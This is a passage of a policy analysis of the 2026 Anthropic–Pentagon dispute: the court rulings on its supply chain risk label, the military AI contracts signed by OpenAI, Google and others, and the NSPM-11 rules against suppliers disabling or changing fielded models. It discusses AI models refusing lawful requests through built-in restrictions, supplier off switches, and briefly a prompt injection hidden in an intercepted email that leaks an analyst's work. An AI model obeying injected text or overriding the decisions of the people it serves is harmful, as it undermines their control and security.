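| The President's order to all agencies | Lin barred the agencies that had acted on it from carrying it out; they can still choose other models |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Set aside |
| The designation under section 3252 | Set aside |
| The exclusion under section 4713 | In force for the Pentagon's contracts and for subcontracts that serve them |

The two results are legally compatible, but the factual findings are harder to reconcile. The same officials took all the measures within a week, and the same memo by Michael supported both designations. Lin found that the officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority found an ordinary contract disagreement. If the Ninth Circuit hears the government's appeal, it will have to decide which account it finds more convincing, and it doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

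The two decisions carry very different weight as precedent. Lin's order binds the government in its dealings with Anthropic, but other judges don't have to follow her reasoning. The September opinion binds later panels of the D.C. Circuit, and because Congress sent every section 4713 case to that court, no other appeals court can develop a competing interpretation. Two judges have in effect set the rule for the whole country, which stands unless the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

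### What other contractors can expect

A company that writes radar software for the Pentagon and billing software for hospitals, for example, has to keep Claude out of the radar work. Neither ruling stops it from using Claude for the hospital work, now that Lin has struck down Hegseth's wider ban, but it would have to keep the two separate and be able to prove it. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company might well do so, which would cause some of the damage that Lin's ruling was supposed to prevent.

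Suppose a different company sells the Pentagon translation software that it has trained not to help with interrogations, and refuses the Pentagon's request for a version without that restriction. The Pentagon could always have bought from someone else, but it can now also argue that the restriction makes the software a supply chain risk and exclude it from other contractors' products. The company would have 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Judging by Anthropic's experience, the exclusion would stay in force while the judges considered the petition, and the company's good intentions would not help.

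Another developer might do better if the limit appeared only in its contract, because Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. But Henderson read his opinion as covering anyone "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions", and the Pentagon's lawyers could quote her warning to argue that the ruling goes that far.

A company would take a risk by publicising its refusal. Under Lin's reasoning, it has a retaliation claim if the government penalises it after it speaks out, but has to rely on other arguments if it refuses quietly. In a section 4713 case, however, the government can cite the refusal itself as the reason for the exclusion, as it did successfully in September.

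### Reactions to the ruling

The ruling alarmed technology companies, whose trade association CCIA had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. CCIA worries that vendors will lose the freedom to set commercial terms, and that uncertainty will discourage them from working with the military. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping that freedom, but Anthropic's supporters in court also included former defence secretary Leon Panetta and retired senior officers, who spent their careers on the government's side of these contracts.

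The government had one outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). In a statement on the California ruling, AFPI agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But it objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Eastman (2026) made a similar argument in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcoming the appeals court's ruling because it meant the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

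There is a good case for this position even if Anthropic acted in good faith. If a manufacturer designed a military radio to block certain channels, the Pentagon would not wait for proof of malice before removing it, because soldiers would face the same problem whether the maker was a saboteur or a pacifist. Sincere convictions might even make the problem worse, because the maker would be less likely to give way under pressure.

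The radio comparison justifies rejecting the product, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do that. Section 4713 adds the power to remove the product from other companies' work, which matters because contractors can build Claude into their own systems. The Pentagon could have banned Claude only from systems where a refusal would endanger an operation. But it would first have had to find those systems, and the majority thought Hegseth was entitled to avoid that delay.

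### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court cases, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's ruling.

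Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The recent *Hesai* decision seems to help Anthropic on the question of notice, because the same court insisted in that case that a company should have a chance to respond before the Pentagon labelled it a danger.

The government can answer most of these arguments. It can say that judges should start with the statute's text, and that Congress chose the words "any person". The secretary's power is limited, because he must make written findings and a court can review them. *Hesai* involved a different law, whereas section 4713 expressly lets an agency act first in an urgent case. And the full court has no conflict with Lin to resolve, since the panel accepted her reading of section 3252.

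The claim of urgency is the weakest part of that reply. Hegseth said the danger was too pressing to give Anthropic notice, but Claude was going to stay on the networks for months anyway, so a few weeks of notice would have done little harm.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse pointed out that in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. If the full court agrees to rehear this case, the September ruling could lose its force before any judge has relied on it, as the *Bernstein* opinion on encryption did in 1999. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

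### How much of a precedent the ruling is

The dispute over the supply chain risk designation is the only one over military AI so far to have produced a legal precedent in the strict sense. The precedent clearly depended on the dispute, because officials had hardly ever used section 4713 and the D.C. Circuit would otherwise have had no reason to decide whether a developer's safety training can count as manipulation. Hegseth's January order, however, would probably have led the Pentagon to move away from Claude even without the designation.

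Later courts have had only two months to cite the ruling, which is little time to judge whether it will be copied. The only visible copying is among contractors' lawyers, whose advice can spread faster than court judgments. The Pentagon may also rarely need to repeat the designation, because it can write its terms into new contracts and end those that go wrong. NSPM-11 also covers such contract measures.

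Whether the ruling stands depends first on the full D.C. Circuit. If it does stand, it could easily outlast the people involved. A future secretary could cancel Anthropic's exclusion in a day, but later secretaries could still rely on the ruling's interpretation of section 4713, perhaps against a company whose politics the current administration likes. The statute gives the heads of other agencies the same power. Even if none of them uses it, a lawyer advising a software company on whether to refuse a government term now has to mention the possibility of exclusion.

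## The agreements OpenAI and other developers signed in 2026

On the night of 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic refused, and it said its own red lines were intact. xAI had signed by 23 February. Google signed in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies.

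Of these companies, only OpenAI appears to have published any contract wording, and it published just a few paragraphs. The Intercept obtained a copy of the 27 February amendment, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. For the other companies, the public has only what officials, spokespeople and unnamed sources have told reporters.

### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

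By mid-February, the Pentagon was demanding the same standard from all four frontier developers. An official said that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted it and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that people close to the talks were less sure those two would agree. OpenAI then negotiated its deal between a Wednesday and a Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that relies partly on private sources.

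In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it signed because it thought the military needed strong models and because it hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

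Many users disliked the deal. The number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He went back to Emil Michael for stronger wording on surveillance, and OpenAI published the new text on 2 March. By the next day, the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

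### The published terms

| Term | What it rules out | Who decides first | Does the limit move if law or policy changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Only what the law and the Pentagon's own protocols rule out | The Pentagon | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Letting the model direct them where law or policy requires human control | The Pentagon | Probably, though OpenAI says no |
| High-stakes decisions | Letting the model make them where the same rules require human approval | The Pentagon | Probably, though OpenAI says no |
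| Domestic surveillance, as revised | Deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data | The Pentagon | Unclear |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Any service without a new agreement | Both sides | No |
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on a weapon or other device | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's safety systems | Whatever its classifiers block | OpenAI, unless unpublished terms allow an override | No |
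| Cleared OpenAI staff | Nothing directly | The Pentagon, with their advice | No |
| Termination | Further use after a violation | OpenAI, within unpublished terms | Yes, if the limit that the Pentagon broke has moved |

### Autonomous weapons

The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not apply to weapons for which no rule requires human control. The main rule is DoD Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate. Anthropic's exception would have kept Claude out of every fully autonomous weapon, including those the directive allows.

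OpenAI's third red line is against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. The clause that implements it has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already require a person's approval.

OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for the base under drone attack in Michael's example, because a ground-based defence system could be connected to a data centre by cable. Anthropic reportedly thought the restriction made no difference, since any such weapon would use its model through the cloud anyway.

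### Domestic surveillance

The first version of the contract prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as judged by existing law. Agencies may lawfully buy and analyse location records, so the contract did little to restrict the use that worried Anthropic most.

The March revision is much stronger. It bars intentional domestic surveillance and adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI's clause could protect a single person, so in one respect it covers more than Anthropic's red line, which concerned mass surveillance.

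Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new wording went beyond current law if both sides acted in good faith. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that covers intercepting communications but not analysing purchased records. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for every phone near a certain street in Tulsa on a certain day would be neither. Finally, the lawyer would point out that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition.

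The argument about "surveillance" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause, which explicitly mentions purchased data. That mention would have no effect if analysing such data could never count as surveillance. The argument about single searches is more troubling, because an analyst could learn a great deal about thousands of people from a few hundred searches. In either case, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and OpenAI might not hear about their decision.

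OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check than one that depends on an analyst's intentions. But it applies to organisations rather than tasks, so a military command outside the intelligence agencies could still use the model for similar work. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, whose commander has also led the NSA. That contract is consistent with the exclusion, but it shows that a permitted customer can have close ties to the NSA.

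Another clause bars the use of the model for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow it. The Act already restricts the military's role in policing, so this clause adds no new limit.

### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

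*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published excerpts of OpenAI's agreement do not lock in the law as it stood at signing. Courts normally judge conduct by the law in force when it happens. The paper cites a railroad that promised a couple free travel for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour its promise. Parties who want the old law to govern can write an explicit "freezing clause", but the excerpts don't contain one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

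They are probably right about the wording. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names and do not exclude later amendments. OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". NSPM-11 has since ordered an update of the directive, so the Pentagon may soon have a newer policy to cite.

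Their doubt about enforcement is less convincing. The railroad had promised something that Congress later prohibited, but a new directive that merely permitted more autonomous weapons would not stop the Pentagon from keeping a promise to leave OpenAI's model out of them. The government accepts software licences that allow less than the law does, and it could accept a fixed limit here too. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that the unpublished parts of the contract may contain one.

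### OpenAI's control over the system

OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, so OpenAI in effect makes the first decision and can stop a use before it happens. This is the biggest practical difference from the Anthropic arrangement. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over these systems, but it has not published the terms that would show whether the Pentagon can order it to remove a block. Tillipman reports that Altman told staff he hoped the company would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI could lose this bargaining power if a rival built a better model.

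The surveillance clause gives OpenAI a stronger contractual basis for classifiers that block surveillance. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a developer that had agreed to "all lawful use" could not then design its safety systems to refuse lawful requests. A classifier that blocked bulk analysis of Americans' location records would be enforcing a specific promise, but OpenAI would find it harder to identify a contract term that allowed a classifier to block a lawful airstrike plan.

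OpenAI also says it is not supplying models with their "guardrails off". The contract documents don't settle whether this is true. A Pentagon document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says it rejected. A government lawyer told The Intercept that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. The 27 February amendment has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

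OpenAI's cleared engineers will help the military use the system, and its cleared safety researchers will stay involved. They could notice a pattern that a classifier misses. But OpenAI has also sent them to make the system useful, and no published terms give them the right to stop an operation. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract if the government breaks it. The February document amends the 2025 prototype agreement, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, which it has not published. The government might also prevent it from leaving. The *Washington Post* reported that officials would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement. OpenAI could leave more easily once the Pentagon had other suppliers, but leaving would then put little pressure on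 the Pentagon.

### Whether OpenAI got what Anthropic wanted

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he described it as a contract that refers to existing legal authorities and includes safety mechanisms that both sides agreed on. This compromise is reasonable from the government's point of view because elected officials continue to decide what is lawful, the developer has some technical safeguards, and no company can forbid a use that Congress permits.

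OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's original one. It has a good case on enforcement, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a request. But Anthropic's written limits were firmer. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes them as restrictions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "surveillance of Americans en masse", with no exception for lawful uses. OpenAI's weapons clause restricts no more than the Pentagon's own policy does.

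According to thezvi, the Pentagon was ready in its last talks with Anthropic to drop most uses of "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. Anthropic was newly willing to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data about Americans. Strangely, a few days later the Pentagon agreed to a clause with OpenAI that names such data and appears to prohibit much of that analysis.

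If that account is right, the Pentagon may have read OpenAI's wording as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer did. It may also have trusted OpenAI more, or decided after a week of bad publicity that it could not risk losing a second supplier. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had given any of the eight companies terms it had not offered Anthropic, and the answer would settle the matter.

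Some critics thought that OpenAI's limits added nothing to existing law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, doubted that they were "substantive restrictions on what DoD could do". That criticism fit the text OpenAI published on 28 February. But even a clause that repeats the law can give a company a new remedy, as Tillipman explains. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could sue the Pentagon for breach of contract. The March wording on purchased data also goes beyond current law, and no law requires the Pentagon to use a model only through its developer's cloud. The criticism still applies to the weapons clause, which the March revision did not change.

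### xAI, Google and the May announcement

| Company | When it agreed | Known wording | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | By 23 February | "All lawful use" | Press reports; a defence official confirmed the deal |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with new text on 2 March | "All lawful purposes", with the limits described above | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Press reports; Google confirmed that it had amended its contract |
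| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's announcement |

xAI's agreement made Grok the first alternative to Claude for classified systems, at least on paper. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude. Lewin's statement implies that xAI's contract includes some safety mechanisms, but nobody has said publicly what they are.

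Google's deal gave the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, which lets the department's own software send requests to the model. Google confirmed this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Most other details come from a report in The Information, which said Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its own systems. If Gemini refused a lawful request, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the settings, whereas OpenAI says it would make that decision itself.

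The Pentagon has a strong reason to prefer Google's version, because commanders can't predict a model's behavior as easily if the supplier can tighten its filters at any time. But Google has given up the kind of control that gives OpenAI a way to enforce its limits.

Shortly before Google signed, ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) reported that the language discussed in its talks with the Pentagon would keep Gemini out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. After the signing, a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. Without the contract, outsiders cannot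 tell whether the Pentagon promised to avoid these uses or only said it did not intend them.

We learn even less from the May announcement. The Pentagon named seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI, had received one of the Pentagon's frontier AI awards in 2025, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. Warren also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

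### Staff protests

Townhall reported that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Dozens of researchers from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then backed Anthropic in court. They argued that current AI could not safely handle fully autonomous targeting and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

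OpenAI revised its agreement soon after the open letter, and Tillipman attributes the revision to public backlash, including the letter and the boycott by users. The boycott probably mattered at least as much as the letter, because OpenAI could see customers leaving hour by hour. The revision strengthened only the wording on surveillance, and OpenAI published no change addressing the employees' concern about autonomous weapons.

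The letter from Google's own employees eventually had about a thousand signatures but achieved even less. Management "dug in its heels" (Fortune, 2026), and no known term changed. The promise about a human in the loop was already part of the talks. Google's employees also had less outside help, since few people choose a search engine or an email account because of its owner's defence contracts, while ChatGPT users could switch to Claude in minutes.

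### What later agreements copied

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard spread to every company on its list. The standard predated OpenAI's agreement, since Hegseth had ordered it into the department's AI contracts in January and xAI had accepted it first. OpenAI showed that a developer could sign and still publish its own limits.

Those limits do not seem to have spread in the same way, even though OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer them to all developers. Google reportedly accepted the opposite arrangement for its safety settings. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the papers it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified agreements, which may include one. There is no public evidence that another developer obtained OpenAI's clause on purchased data.

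Competition made it harder for a developer to refuse the Pentagon, and both sides knew this. In February a Pentagon official admitted that Claude would be difficult to replace because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Each new agreement made replacing it easier. Altman told his staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." By May, officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a *New York Times* report that Warren cites. The Pentagon can reply that suppliers are supposed to compete for its business, and that having several keeps it from depending on one.

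The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI won its extra wording in the week the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, when xAI was the only other frontier developer with a classified agreement. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon had more developers to choose from, and reportedly got less control. But Google may have asked for less, since it had deleted its ban on weapons work in 2025.

Google could still turn down individual projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon did not publicly punish Google, and signed the classified agreement with it in April. Google's withdrawal left the Pentagon free to hire another company, whereas Anthropic had tried to limit a model that the Pentagon was already using and could not yet replace.

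## Government-wide rules written after the dispute

On 5 June 2026, a little over three months after he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The published text does not mention Anthropic, but several provisions address complaints the Pentagon made in that dispute, and they apply to every supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA) has also drafted a clause for civilian contracts that borrows the Pentagon's language, and Congress has been working on rules in the defence authorization bill for 2027.

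### The no-disable requirement

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on disabling systems addresses Emil Michael's warning to the California court in March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation.

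The wording leaves some doubt about whether a supplier may keep an off switch at all, because the phrase about approval could apply only to modifications. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, nobody should be able to disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval", which applies the phrase to all three actions. On that reading, a supplier could still shut down a faulty model if an official agreed.

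The requirement concerns what a company is able to do, whatever its intentions. Anthropic could do very little to a model on the Pentagon's networks, whereas OpenAI hosts its own model and can block requests. Taken literally, section 2(c) is therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI than for Anthropic, even though the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. The Pentagon could solve this by approving OpenAI's safety systems in advance or by insisting on an override.

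Even if a contract forbids a developer to disable a model the government uses, the developer would still have the technical ability to do so. To remove that ability, the government would need to run its own copy of the model's weights on computers the developer cannot reach. Developers would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable property, and the government would have to maintain a system it had not built. NSPM-11 leaves the choice of method to the agencies.

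The government has good reasons for the rule, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. Section 2(c) covers adversaries as well as companies, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into a developer's network could use the developer's off switch. Commanders also need models that keep working if the developer goes bankrupt.

But the rule could delay security fixes. If OpenAI learned that hidden text in an intercepted email could make its model reveal an analyst's other work, its engineers would want to fix the model within hours. The fix might well be a material modification, which would require approval, and the Pentagon might want to test the new version first. The flaw would remain in the meantime. Officials could avoid most such delays by approving certain kinds of security fix in advance.

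The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the public text of NSPM-11. Section 2(c) deals with control over a fielded system, and a purely contractual red line such as Anthropic's gives the supplier no technical control. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier can prevent use if it is entitled to end the contract for breach. Still, the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" is based on Hegseth's January memo, and NSPM-11 does not expressly extend that demand to the CIA or any other agency.

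### Ending contracts and adding suppliers

Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor. An integrator like Palantir could lose work because of its model supplier's conduct, which gives it a reason to avoid suppliers that argue with the government.

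It is hard to tell what conduct would qualify, because most of the policies are instructions to agencies. A developer that twice changed a fielded model without permission would clearly qualify. The case is harder if a developer refused an "any lawful use" clause in three negotiations. It would not have interfered with any system that troops rely on, but an unsympathetic official could say it was obstructing the policy of making frontier models available "without delay".

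Agencies must act "to the maximum extent permissible by law", so section 3(b) relies on their existing powers to end contracts. In an ordinary federal contract, the government can terminate for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means paying for work already done. It can also terminate for default if the contractor has failed to perform, and may then charge the contractor for the extra cost of a replacement. Neither route requires the written findings that the D.C. Circuit reviewed in Anthropic's case. NSPM-11 creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, but a company could still argue, as Anthropic did in California, that the real reason for the government's action was the company's public criticism.

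The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), singles out these terminations and expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. If they do, a developer's main protection will be the wording it negotiates before signing.

Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year, for reasons that include operational need, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. NSPM-11 does not require them to tell Congress and does not specify whether they can renew a waiver. A one-year waiver would have covered the removal of Claude, which took about seven months, but the next model could take longer to remove if agencies have built more software on it.

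Section 4(a) is meant to make such removals less disruptive. It gave agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The memorandum blames previous administrations for dependence on single vendors. That is partly fair, since Claude reached classified networks in the last months of the Biden administration. But the Pentagon started using Claude Gov under Trump and was still relying on Anthropic alone for classified work a year later.

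For a commander, a second model that already works may be more useful than a promise from the first supplier. It protects against outages and bad updates as well as refusals, and it lets the Pentagon drop a supplier without proving anything about its conduct. But each extra model needs testing, security approval and connections to military data. The Pentagon also has to keep using the spare models enough to know they work, which is hard to justify when everyone prefers one model.

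### Surveillance and the rules from 2024

Section 2(d) bars national security agencies from using AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", censor free speech or embed ideological bias. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, and requires that accountability to keep pace with what AI can do.

Those words would probably not stop an analyst from using purchased location records to map the lives of several thousand residents. Section 2(d) permits the search if the agency's lawyers consider it lawful and a supervisor authorises it. On surveillance, Trump thus adopted the Pentagon's position in the dispute that obeying the law is enough. Presidents often restrict their own agencies further than the law requires, as President Biden did for AI in 2024, though the administration can argue that a president should not create a ban that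 Congress has declined to pass.

NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, which included a framework for AI use. The framework prohibited certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and kept a human in the loop for presidential decisions on using nuclear weapons. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws and policies, NSM-25 applied mainly to the government, not the private sector.

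The 2024 rules mostly limited what agencies could do with AI. NSPM-11 keeps some of those limits in general terms, but its most detailed requirements limit what suppliers are able to do to the agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as one from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first".

Anthropic would not have got its surveillance limit from NSM-25 either. The framework did not forbid bulk analysis of purchased data, though it might have required an agency to assess the risks first. An inspector general can read such an assessment later, but it doesn't stop an agency determined to go ahead.

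Critics and defenders of NSPM-11 disagree about the value of an agency's own rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The White House calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the order for updated military policies and more technical staff. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends NSPM-11 as a way to turn American AI into a strategic advantage.

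EPIC has the stronger case on the text, because a list of prohibited uses identifies specific things an official can refuse to do. The defenders' case depends on what agencies write next. Section 3(c) required a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, following the rules for civilian agencies as closely as possible. A strict policy would restore much of what Trump rescinded.

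That policy was due on 3 September, together with a classified annex, a plan for secure computing and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Tasks due on 3 October included the procurement changes, a strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing models. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to announce that they have finished any of these, and outsiders cannot check the classified annex. The Pentagon had visibly moved work to other suppliers by September, but under agreements it had signed before Trump issued the memorandum, so this does not show that it met the October deadline.

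### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued DoD Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions allow autonomous weapons but require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both also require realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

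The 2023 version kept this structure. It updated the list of reviewers, set up a working group to advise them, and required the weapons to be consistent with the AI ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the US government explained that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that a person need not control each shot by hand. A ship's captain may exercise judgment by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun, where it points and what kind of target it may engage. The gun can then shoot down missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The same phrase could cover a drone that searches a wide area for tanks for several hours, where the commander knows far less about what the weapon will encounter. The directive sets no minimum for how much the commander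 must know.

Both versions of the directive exempt a system from senior review if it defends a staffed base against a sudden mass attack, fires only at objects, not people, and has an operator supervising it. Pentagon policy had therefore accepted the kind of weapon in Michael's example, in which a hundred drones attack a base, for more than a decade, while Anthropic's red line could have kept Claude out of it. This supports the Pentagon's complaint that one supplier was trying to be stricter than established policy. Anthropic could answer that the exemption was written for much simpler machines, and that their makers could test responses to an incoming missile far more thoroughly than anyone can test a language model.

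*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) sees a gap in the current policy because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. Crowell & Moring thought the revision Trump ordered might radically change the American approach. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the revision, and the 2023 text seems to be the latest available version.

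The Pentagon has begun planning for the weapons without the definitions. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

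NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review of the directive. That makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, and a review could add safeguards as easily as remove them. But the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract depends on "Department policy", so each revision could also change that limit.

### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA's draft would put the "any lawful" language into civilian agencies' contracts. Those that order through GSA can change very little in its master agreement, so an agency satisfied with a developer's usual limits could not easily keep them.

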